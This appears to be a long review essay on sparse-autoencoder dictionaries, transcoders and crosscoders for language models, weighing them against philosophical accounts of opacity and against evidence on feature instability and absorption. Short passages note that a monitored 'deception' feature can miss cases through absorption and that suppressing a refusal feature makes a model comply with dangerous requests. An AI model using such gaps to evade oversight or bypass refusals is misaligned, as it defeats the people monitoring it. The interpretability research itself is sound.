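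Shortly afterwards, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million features on GPT-4, using activations from 40 billion tokens. In their experiments, up to 90% of the features died when they did nothing to prevent it. To prevent this, they set each feature's encoder weights equal to its decoder direction at the start of training, and added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Only 7% of the features in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead. That left about 15 million working features, more than in Anthropic's dictionary, which was twice the size.

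TopK fixes the number of active features in advance. Gao and colleagues set this number to 32 and found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy.

The big open releases since then have narrower dictionaries but cover far more of each model. Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, December 2025) has dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. Most of the dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 features. The widest, available at four depths in each model, have about a million, roughly a thirtieth as many as Anthropic's largest. McDougall and colleagues set the dictionaries' target number of active features between 10 and 150.

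The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides a dictionary for every layer of seven Alibaba models. Each dictionary has between 32,000 and 128,000 features, with exactly 50 or 100 active on each token. Almost none of the dictionaries have a significant number of dead features. One model has 48 layers with 128,000 features each, or more than six million in total.

The method also works on much larger models. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes sparse autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports that the company collected three billion activations overnight from another large model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

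It is unclear how large a dictionary would have to be. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the larger a dictionary must be to contain a feature for it. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. But they had no estimate of how many features there are and doubted whether "all the features" was the right way to think about it. Ronge and colleagues likewise object that nobody has defined a complete set of features. Without that definition, nobody can say what fraction of the model a dictionary covers, though a larger one may contain more useful features.

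The training text matters as well as the size. Templeton and colleagues left out conversations between users and an assistant, although Claude is built for such conversations. McDougall and colleagues gave their dictionaries extra training on the chat versions of the Gemma models, using real users' prompts and the models' replies. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also argues for studying chat models and provides dictionaries for three of Alibaba's, but trains them on educational web pages.

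### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activation at one point in a model. It leaves out the calculation that leads from one activation to the next, whereas the climate team's program sorted calculations into groups. Transcoders are meant to fill this gap. They use sparse features to imitate the MLP, the part of a layer that contains the neurons.

The equations are nearly the same as before. If x is what goes into the MLP and y is what comes out, then

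f = σ(W_e x + b_e)

ŷ = W_d f + b_d,

where σ is ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU. Training reduces ‖y − ŷ‖², the distance to the layer's *output*, while keeping f sparse. Suppose that a layer receives an activation that stands for the Golden Gate Bridge and adds information about San Francisco. A sparse autoencoder trained on the output could have a feature that shows San Francisco is now present. A transcoder could have a feature that responds to the bridge in the input and writes San Francisco into the output, which would tell the reader what the layer did.

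Transcoders also make it easier to follow a calculation through several layers. McDougall and colleagues explain that if researchers hold the attention heads fixed, the direct connection between features in two transcoders is linear. The contributions of earlier features to a later feature's score therefore add up, and researchers can say how much each one contributed. They use this to draw attribution graphs, diagrams of the features that led to a particular answer.

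Some of what an MLP does may be no more than a weighted sum of its inputs, and it would be wasteful to use sparse features for that. A skip transcoder therefore adds a direct route from input to output:

ŷ = W_d f + b_d + W_skip x.

McDougall and colleagues found that this gave more accurate copies for the same number of active features. They argue that it also makes attribution cleaner, because the features only have to account for what the direct route cannot. But readers get no feature or label for whatever passes along the direct route.

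A transcoder can match a layer's output without using the layer's method. For example, a small network that learned modular addition through a Fourier transform gives the same answers as a program that adds and carries. A transcoder that added and carried could reproduce the network's answers perfectly while misrepresenting how the network computed them. To rule this out, researchers have to change something inside the original model and check that the effect is the one the transcoder predicts.

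### Crosscoders

Both methods described so far treat each layer separately, but training doesn't require a model to keep a feature in one layer. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that some representations span several. Templeton and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition and consider it a fundamental problem. They chose the residual stream partly because it adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, which should combine the parts of a feature that those layers produce. But it can't include parts that later layers add.

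Separate dictionaries can also repeat the same concept many times. When McDougall and colleagues joined single-layer dictionaries into one covering several layers, many features from different layers stood for roughly the same concept. They solved the problem by going through the layers in order and, each time they picked a feature, removing the most similar one in the later layers.

A crosscoder joins the activations from several layers into one long list and learns a single set of features for all of them. Each feature has one activity, but a different direction in each layer, so that the reconstruction for layer *l* is

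x̂ˡ = W_dˡ f + b_dˡ.

A feature that persists through four layers then appears once in the list instead of four times. In the version that McDougall and colleagues use, each feature takes its input from one layer and can help rebuild only that layer and later ones, because information in a language model flows forwards. Their crosscoders span four layers of each Gemma 3 model and have about 64,000 to a million features, with a target of 50 or 150 active at once.

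A cross-layer transcoder combines the two ideas. Its features take input from one layer and contribute to the outputs of several. On a test prompt, McDougall and colleagues needed fewer of these features than ordinary transcoder features to account for a given share of the influence on the model's answer. But the number of weights in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers, and they trained them only for their two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion weights.

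Crosscoders can span models as well as layers. If researchers train one on the combined activations of two models reading the same text, some features will have a substantial direction in both models and others in only one. An overseer could use this to look for what further training has changed in a model.

*SharedSAE* (2026) learns one dictionary for language models with different architectures. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, which convert its activations into the shared features and back. Researchers can add a new model without changing the dictionary or the features' descriptions. This would save a lot of labelling, but researchers would still need to check that descriptions based on one model's activations are also true of the new model's.

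## Which kinds of opacity could features remove?

Dictionary methods describe what is in a model's activations or, for transcoders, how a layer gets from its input to its output. People who call a neural network opaque often mean something else, perhaps that nobody can say why training produced its weights or that the company won't let them inspect it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell identified in 2016: scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. Labeling features in ordinary words may help readers with little technical knowledge. A dictionary does nothing about secrecy, because researchers can't train one without access to the activations.

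The remaining opacity is the kind that skilled engineers with full access still face, and philosophers have divided it in several ways. *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (2025), by University of Luxembourg philosophers Raleigh and Knoks, cites the dictionary research by Bricken and colleagues alongside the main philosophical accounts.

### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) distinguishes three things a person can know about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules the program uses to turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

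She argues that having one of these does not guarantee having another. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, for example, implemented the same model with two standard cosmology packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that cosmologists hadn't known about. The scientists knew which calculation they wanted, but not everything the code was doing. When cosmic rays corrupt data in a balloon-borne telescope, nobody can discover this by studying the algorithm or the code.

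Creel thinks neural networks mainly lack functional transparency. Someone with the weights and an image could trace every neuron's response and predict the image's classification, but they still wouldn't know why the network got the image right, or how much each neuron contributed. A map of the parts, which helps with ordinary software, is not enough when the parts are as tiny, simple and numerous as neurons.

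If a dictionary of features works as intended, researchers can use it to state rules that would be very hard to state in terms of neurons, such as "when the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge and the question asks for a city, the model answers San Francisco". But a sparse autoencoder provides only the terms for this rule. A strongly active "Golden Gate Bridge" feature indicates what the text is about, but not what the model will do with that information. To establish the rule, researchers need transcoders, attribution graphs or experiments in which they change the feature.

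Creel accepts partial forms of functional transparency, which don't require a complete set of rules. One of her examples is LIME, a tool that explains single decisions by fitting a simple model to a program's behaviour on similar cases. Applied to a program that diagnoses patients, LIME might list "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" as the reasons for a diagnosis of flu, although the program actually weighed hundreds or thousands of tiny factors. Creel counts the list as partial transparency because it picks out what mattered to that decision and can expose strange correlations, such as toe injuries predicting short-sightedness. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, observes that explanations of deep networks are often easy to interpret but lack a fuller account behind them that is faithful to the network's computation. Explanations in terms of features should be able to meet Creel's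 standard. Their advantage over LIME is that a dictionary of features starts from the model's internal activity, where researchers can also intervene to check an explanation, while LIME queries the program from outside.

The prospects for structural transparency are worse. A structural account of a language model would explain how its weights carry out the algorithm. Transcoders come closest to this, but a transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs by a different method, so even a perfect map of the transcoder might not explain how the layer produces them. The map would also be enormous, since two transcoders with 16,000 features each have 256 million possible direct connections between them. Part of Creel's complaint about neurons was that there are too many, and a dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has neurons.

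Features provide only part of run transparency. A record of which features were active on a prompt gives people readable information about that run. It may also reveal something about the training data, which Creel counts as part of run transparency. In her example, Google researchers used an image-recognition network to generate pictures of dumbbells. The pictures included forearms and biceps, so the researchers suspected that the training data contained no dumbbells without an arm holding them. A "dumbbell" feature that was also active on bare forearms would raise the same suspicion. However, if a hardware fault corrupted an activation, the dictionary would decompose it into features like any other. A reader might notice that the features made no sense for the prompt, but could not tell from them that the hardware was to blame.

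### How a network learned and what it learned

Florian Boge (2022), as summarised in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, divides the opacity of deep networks differently, into h-opacity, which concerns *how* a network learns, and w-opacity, which concerns *what* it learns. He regards the two as independent, since researchers can study either without the other.

Boge's main example of w-opacity comes from particle physics. In 2014, Baldi and colleagues trained programs to pick out simulated collisions that had produced a particle of interest. Physicists usually help such programs by using the basic measurements to calculate more informative quantities, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before the detector could register it. Without these quantities, the simpler programs did much worse, but a deep network lost only a little accuracy. The network had apparently learned to compute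 equivalents of the missing quantities.

Chang and colleagues (2018) tested which quantities a network relied on by removing all information about one quantity from the data and measuring how much worse the network performed. Once they had removed both the mass and a quantity related to the particles' directions, the network did no better than chance.

Their method works for quantities somebody has already thought of. Boge worries about discovery, where a network may exploit a pattern no scientist has a concept for. Dictionary methods look promising here because researchers don't specify the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder trained on a physics network could isolate an unfamiliar quantity as a single feature, and physicists could then look at the collisions that activate it most.

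They would still have to work out what the feature means. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) argues that translating the output of unsupervised models, which find patterns without labelled examples, into scientific concepts can require theoretical assumptions about the subject the model is meant to help explain. A person or language model labelling the new feature might only be able to name the nearest familiar quantity. This is probably a smaller problem for language models, which learn from human text and so learn many things that people have words for, but it doesn't disappear. The small network that used a Fourier transform for modular addition also learned from a task that people understand well, and its method still surprised them.

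Features of a finished model do almost nothing to reduce h-opacity. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) calls the training procedure itself transparent, but people can't explain why it ended with these weights and not others. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) attributes this difficulty to three characteristics that training shares with complex systems in nature: small differences at the start can have large effects later, the process feeds back on itself, and the effect of any one element depends on its context.

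Researchers could train dictionaries on copies of a model saved at different stages of training and see roughly when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature appeared. This would give them a useful history of what the model had learned, but they still wouldn't know which texts were responsible for the feature, or whether it would have appeared if training had started from other random weights. These questions matter even to someone who only cares about the finished model. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* suggests that a better understanding of learning would probably also help explain a network's predictions, because learning produces the function that makes them.

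### Representations that humans cannot read

In 2017, Rafael Alvarado (not the Alvarado who wrote *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*) and Paul Humphreys drew attention to representational opacity, the problem of systems whose representations humans cannot read. This is the kind of opacity that dictionaries address most directly.

A network can be opaque even to someone who has complete information about it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that a deep network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since people can write down the function it computes, but they generally can't interpret the parts of that function in terms of whatever the network is about. Creel likewise traces some of the opacity that nobody can eliminate to a difference in kind between the factors behind a machine's classifications and what people would accept as reasons. A complete list of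 those factors would explain little. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) draws a practical conclusion from Humphreys's idea that opacity is relative to the knower. For many people, knowing more of a network's weights would not make it less opaque, because weights are the wrong kind of element for them to know about.

An accurate label makes a feature the right kind of element for far more people by translating a list of numbers into words such as "Golden Gate Bridge". They can use the label whether researchers who label a dictionary are making a representation or uncovering one. Which description one accepts depends on what one thinks a representation is. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) discusses a family of views on which a scientific representation has to serve the needs of limited knowers like us. On such a view, an activation that nobody can read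 doesn't yet represent anything for scientists, so the researchers are making a representation when they label it.

The translation leaves out any part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so that part gets no label. The translation can also break up a representation that only makes sense as a whole, like the circle that Engels found for the days of the week. If the model's factors differ in kind from human reasons, ordinary words will sometimes describe them poorly, and a familiar label could hide the mismatch.

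### Søgaard's test

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, would not expect readable parts to be enough to remove a network's opacity. He investigates which properties are sufficient to make neural networks opaque, and distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* when experts who inspect it cannot say "why, in general, it predicts an output" as a result of an input. It is *training-opaque* when they cannot say how, in general, its parameters (mainly weights, in a language model) resulted from its training data. He compares explaining inference to a doctor telling a patient "this patch on the X-ray looks like a tumour", which explains the diagnosis by the case at hand. He compares explaining training to the doctor saying "your symptoms match those of past patients who had cancer", which explains it by the doctor's experience.

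He considers five properties that other writers have blamed:

- size, meaning a very large number of parameters
- continuity, meaning that the network calculates with continuous values and not discrete symbols
- nonlinearity, meaning that outputs are not simple weighted sums of inputs
- instrumentality, meaning that nobody has assigned a meaning to the internal parts
- incrementality, meaning that training adjusts the parameters a little at a time, on small batches of data in a particular order.

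Søgaard starts with a model that everybody finds transparent and adds one property at a time. If the model becomes opaque, that property is sufficient for opacity. He rejects the reverse test, removing a property to see whether a network becomes transparent, because opacity may have several sources. If a book is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, shortening the sentences won't make it easy.

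He uses two transparent models. A decision tree is a set of nested if-else rules. For example, a tree might put red cylinders and blue boxes in one class and blue cylinders and red boxes in the other. Naive Bayes treats each piece of evidence as independent. To classify a film review as positive or negative, it combines the probabilities attached to individual words. When these models are small, people can calculate their predictions by hand.

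Neither continuity nor nonlinearity is enough to make a model opaque. Naive Bayes works with continuous probabilities and a decision tree is nonlinear, yet both are transparent. Instrumentality isn't enough either. Søgaard compares an internal unit of a network to a quantity such as mass, which combines volume and density. A small decision tree doesn't become opaque because one of its rules refers to mass. If a unit combines too many inputs for anyone to grasp, he attributes the opacity to the number of inputs.

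Søgaard concludes that size alone makes a model inference-opaque, and offers the bold hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. Nearly no one could follow a decision tree with millions of nested if-else statements, although each statement is as clear as in a small tree. Naive Bayes is a harder case for his view because its parameters are independent, so it seems that a patient reader could go through them one by one and find the important ones. Søgaard replies that there may be no small set of important ones. A 50-word positive review might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a 100-word review eight and four. "These eight words outweigh these four" is a crude but adequate explanation of the verdict on the longer review. But as reviews get longer still, the number of relevant words soon exceeds what anyone can hold in short-term memory.

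Training-opacity comes instead from incremental training, unless the procedure is certain to reach the same result regardless of the order of the data. Size doesn't cause it, since even in a huge Naive Bayes model one can calculate any single probability from the training data. Søgaard argues that a neural network with just two parameters would be training-opaque, because thousands or millions of examples may have influenced each parameter and nobody keeps a record of their order. If he is right, making a finished network easy to read cannot remove its training-opacity.

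### Millions of readable parts

Labels mainly address instrumentality, because they give meanings to internal parts that had none. Søgaard's argument implies that this is not enough. Suppose a small decision tree has rules in plain words, such as "if the text mentions a bridge". If it grew to 12 million rules, roughly the number of working features in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, each rule would still be readable, but nobody could inspect the tree and say why, in general, it gives the answers it does. The dictionary explains even less, because the tree's rules lead to an answer, while a list of features omits the connections through which they produce one.

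Labels may still help a lot. Søgaard's test identifies properties that are sufficient for opacity by themselves, but a property that fails it can still make a large model harder to understand. If opacity comes in degrees, as San Pedro argues, 12 million parts are surely less opaque with meanings than without.

Size also matters less when the parts follow a pattern. Anyone who recognises a multiplication table can explain every entry, even if there are a billion of them. Likewise, researchers who had recognised the Fourier method in the modular addition network could explain its answers in general without going through the weights one at a time. Size alone therefore doesn't seem sufficient to make a model inference-opaque. It is more defensible to say that size makes a model inference-opaque when no short description captures what the model does. Researchers may be able to organise a language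 model's features into a manageable number of patterns, but a dictionary doesn't provide that organisation.

Søgaard recommends looking for shorter descriptions, but warns that they leave more out. He proposes choosing a description that minimises a weighted sum of its size and its departure from the network. A sparse autoencoder's loss looks very similar, since it combines squared error with a penalty on feature activity. But the penalty depends on the features active on a single input. Researchers fix the number of features in the dictionary before training, so nothing in the loss discourages a dictionary of millions. The method is designed to give short descriptions of single activations, which does not guarantee a short description of the whole model.

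### A few features at a time

Defenders of dictionary methods can reply that nobody needs to keep 12 million features in mind, because fewer than 300 are active on a typical token, and other dictionaries use 50 or 100 per token. A reader who wants to know why the model gave a certain answer can ignore the inactive features.

Whether this satisfies Søgaard's definition depends on the words "in general". Suppose a decision tree reaches every prediction through 20 yes-or-no questions, each depending on the answers so far. The tree contains about a million questions, but only 20 apply to any one case. It is transparent if "in general" means that an expert can usually explain any single prediction she looks at, and sparse features might make a language model transparent in the same sense. But if the definition requires her to explain how a model gets from inputs to outputs overall, the tree is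 opaque, and so is the language model, even with sparse features.

His examples don't settle this. The argument about film reviews concerns the number of words that matter to one decision, and by that standard a ten-word review is easy to explain even if the classifier's vocabulary has a million words. But his remark about trees with millions of statements seems to concern the whole tree. This broader reading fits his wording better. He also supports his conclusion about size with Humphreys's idea that a process is opaque when a scientist cannot know all the factors that matter, and the questions on branches that a given decision doesn't use still matter to how the tree works.

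Creel gives an independent reason to prefer the broader reading. She considers the proposal that a program is transparent if a person can step through the process linking an input to an output, and asks whether a program would count if the only path anyone could trace led immediately to an error message. She accepts that knowing a few paths leaves people better off, but this is a weaker form of transparency and cannot replace transparency of the whole program.

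The reply has trouble even with single predictions, because the small numbers are for one token at one layer. The largest Qwen-Scope dictionaries cover a model with 48 layers. With 50 active features per token at each layer, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would produce 2.4 million feature activations. Many of these are repeats of the same features, and most probably have little influence on the answer, so an attribution graph can pick out the ones that matter most. The explanation then depends on how well the graph separates important features from unimportant ones.

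Inactive features can matter too. Suppose a model gives someone dangerous instructions because a feature that normally leads it to refuse stayed at zero. The list of active features might describe the request accurately and still omit the reason the model complied. To find that reason, the reader would have to know which of the millions of inactive features should have been active, which requires knowing something about how the model behaves on other prompts.

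Researchers can acquire such knowledge piece by piece. If they suppress the refusal feature on thousands of varied prompts and find that this reliably makes the model comply, they have learned something general about the model, even though they don't understand most of its other features. This is progress against inference-opacity on the broader reading, but it comes from the experiments. The small number of active features only makes those experiments easier to plan.

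| Kind of opacity | What a dictionary could change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Functional (Creel) | Gives researchers words for stating the model's rules | A list of features does not include the rules |
| Structural (Creel) | Offers more meaningful parts than neurons, and transcoders link them | The parts are very numerous, and the model may use a different method |
| Run (Creel) | Shows which features were active on a prompt, and may hint at quirks in the training data | Does not identify hardware faults |
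| What the network learned (Boge) | May isolate properties that nobody thought to look for | Does not supply concepts that people lack |
| How the network learned (Boge); training-opacity (Søgaard) | May show when features appeared, if researchers saved copies during training | Does not explain why training led to these weights |
| Representational (Rafael Alvarado and Humphreys) | Translates many activations into words | Leaves out what it fails to rebuild, and can split up what belongs together |
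| Inference-opacity (Søgaard) | Helps explain single predictions and find some general patterns | Does not make millions of parts understandable as a whole |

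## Are features the model's own parts, and what do they miss?

A dictionary makes a model less opaque only if its features correspond to something the model uses. If they are products of the dictionary's training method, their labels describe the dictionary more than the model. The evidence suggests that many features reflect something the model learned, but which ones researchers find depends on the dictionary's size, its training rule and chance. Every dictionary also leaves out part of the activations, and that part gets no label.

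### The case that features are real

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain explanations that researchers can extract. A network that had only memorised its training examples would have no general method to discover, but one that handles new examples well must have learned regularities in the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the internal structure it formed in learning them already explains its behaviour. On this view, researchers who describe that structure correctly have found an explanation rather than invented one.

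They call an explanation behaviourally faithful to a model if it produces the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. A program that adds and carries would be behaviourally faithful to the small network that learned modular addition, but it would fail the stricter standard because the network uses a Fourier transform.

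This is a reason to look for parts inside a network, but it doesn't show that sparse autoencoders find them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say in a footnote that they don't commit to the kind of feature that sparse autoencoders assume. Their standard also compares activations, so it can't distinguish between two dictionaries that rebuild the same activations equally well from different directions.

Features that recur in separately trained models would be better evidence, since the quirks of one dictionary couldn't explain them. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe the universality hypothesis in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. It predicts that similar networks trained on similar data will form similar internal circuits. They add that if the hypothesis were false, the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed. That is a reason to hope the hypothesis is true,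 but it isn't evidence for it.

There is some evidence that different language models have similar features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work in which Wang and colleagues identified corresponding features in language models with different architectures. *SharedSAE* likewise uses one dictionary for several architectures. But all these models learned from human text, and the same family of methods produced the features, so either fact could explain some of the resemblance.

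### Larger dictionaries give different features

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, some features split. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary it became three features: one for the letters, one for the digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. This could be harmless, since the two dictionaries may describe the same thing at different levels of detail.

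Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries only add detail of this kind. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't break down into smaller ones). They trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and also used two of Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2.

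Researchers tested completeness by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature had added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the feature had duplicated information already there. They found both kinds of feature. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 had nothing like it. On text where this feature was active, squared error rose by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger one. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

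To test whether features can be broken into simpler parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It described each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones from a list of 2,304. For example, it split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given the labels of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so they don't fully describe a typical feature.

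The training loss encourages such combinations, as it did with "Golden Gate Bridge" in the three-direction example, and a larger dictionary has room for more of them. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, a dictionary with six features needs two to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine can have a feature for each combination, so it needs only one.

Leask and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct dictionary size and that researchers should choose one to suit the task. They studied only two models and no dictionaries as large as Anthropic's, but later work has not overturned the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) still cites it as showing that features don't give a unique decomposition of a model's activity.

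### Features with holes in them

A feature can also fail to activate on an input that fits its label. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, asked Gemma 2 for the first letters of words and looked for features that tracked the answer. One of Google's dictionaries has a feature that seems to mean "starts with S". It activates on most words that begin with S, but not on "short", even though the model can spell the word. A feature for the word "short" activates instead.

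Chanin and colleagues showed that this second feature carried the missing information. Switching it off strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. When they removed the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S", switching off the remainder had no significant effect. They call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

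This happens because it lowers the training loss. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. Two separate features would have a total activity of 2. A single feature pointing between them reconstructs the activation just as well with an activity of √2 (about 1.41). The single feature therefore has a lower penalty, whether the loss penalizes total activity or the number of active features. The dictionary keeps a "starts with S" feature for other words, but that feature doesn't activate on "short".

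Chanin and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that this kind of hierarchy is the cause. They built activations from four known features, and when these occurred independently, an autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly. They then made one feature occur only with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The autoencoder learned a general feature that was inactive whenever the specific one was present.

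Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2, and was more common in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer active features. The count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed information. An overseer who watches a feature labelled "deception" would have the same problem. The feature could activate on every example used to label it and still fail to activate on a common kind of deception that has its own feature.

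Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied the opposite case, which they also call absorption, where the general feature replaces the specific ones. Suppose *k* related concepts are present, such as apple, banana and pear. Each consists of a shared "fruit" direction plus a part of its own with length α. If each active feature adds λ to the loss, describing the concepts separately costs λk. Describing them with "fruit" alone costs λ for the feature and α²k for the error. The two are equal when

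λ = α²k / (k − 1),

and above this value the dictionary does better by dropping the specific concepts. With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two concepts and about 1.1 for ten, so a weaker penalty is enough to merge them when many are present at once. The formula predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 of their simulated settings. Autoencoders that they actually trained came close in 12 of 16.

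The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which contains a series of nested dictionaries. The smallest has to rebuild the activations on its own, so its features must stay general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that this design substantially reduces absorption and splitting in Gemma 2 but doesn't guarantee that another training run will produce the same features. *Tree SAE* (2026) says that such designs still don't show which features are special cases of others. The evidence of improvement comes from SAEBench, a standard set of tests. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two of its measures should not be used and that the others are noisier than researchers had thought. Absorption is a smaller problem than it was in 2024, but nobody has solved it.

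### The same data and a different start

An autoencoder starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If its features were simply the model's own parts, changing the seed shouldn't change them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched features between the two autoencoders and counted a match as shared if the features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for most unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space, and 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

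For Pythia 160M, a small open model, 42% of about 32,000 features were shared. For Meta's much larger Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 features were shared. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features had poor labels, which suggests they were noise, but some had very good ones. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only its label could usually tell which texts would activate it. The closest feature in the other dictionary was unrelated, so a researcher with only that dictionary would have had no sign that anything was missing.

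Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale and got a more encouraging result. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features and 64 active at a time. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features were stable, which they define as reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used larger dictionaries on different models and required a match in both the encoder and the decoder.

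Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable features degraded the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Substrings, or fragments of words, appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features, compared with 11% for stable features, which more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

More training reduced the share of unstable features, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) also states in its subtitle that "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility". The training rule makes a bigger difference. With the older penalty on total activity, fewer than 1% of features were unstable, but the dictionaries described the activations less accurately, leaving about 14 to 17% of the variation unexplained, compared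 with 11% for TopK.

### Stable subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a defense of the unstable features. These features might differ from one dictionary to the next but together cover the same subspace, a smaller space within the space of activations. Similarly, two people could describe the same plane with no direction in common if one gave positions on a map as distances north and east and the other gave them as distances northeast and northwest.

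The evidence fits this account. The unstable features of one dictionary covered fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main dimensions they covered closely approximated those in other dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from any seed, but a learned feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The mechanism can therefore produce unstable features, though they caution that it may not explain all of those in real models.

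Zhang and colleagues reached a compatible result by changing the model's activations. Pushing the activations of Pythia 160M along the general direction for a family of words made the model favour the general word, and pushing them the other way had the opposite effect. But the direction for a specific member worked equally well, so the effect came from the family's subspace rather than from one feature within it.

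If this reply is right, the unstable features reflect something real, but their labels don't describe it. Each label applies to a single direction, and in these subspaces the seed determines which direction is chosen. Researchers would have to label the whole subspace, as they would for the circle that represents the days of the week, but current dictionaries don't mark which features belong together.

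### Features of a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers, so the models had no learned abilities. They then trained sparse autoencoders on these models, had a language model label the features, and tested how well it could use the labels to recognise the text that activated each feature.

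In many settings, the scores for the random models were about as good as those for the trained models. The two sets of scores overlapped for the largest model and were easier to tell apart for small models. A control that replaced each word with fresh random noise scored close to guessing.

A random network can have readable features because its input is already orderly. The network turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word. Heap and colleagues found a difference between random and trained networks that the label scores didn't reflect. Features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while those of trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if the trained networks were forming more abstract concepts.

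*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) extended the criticism by making parts of the autoencoder random instead. In the most successful version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction. On Gemma 2, this version scored 0.87 on label quality (0.90 with normal training) and 0.73 on a test of editing specific facts (0.72 with normal training).

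This is less damaging to dictionaries than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still get 36% of its squared length from training, which is a lot in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions, the share of variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders rather than a rejection of the method.

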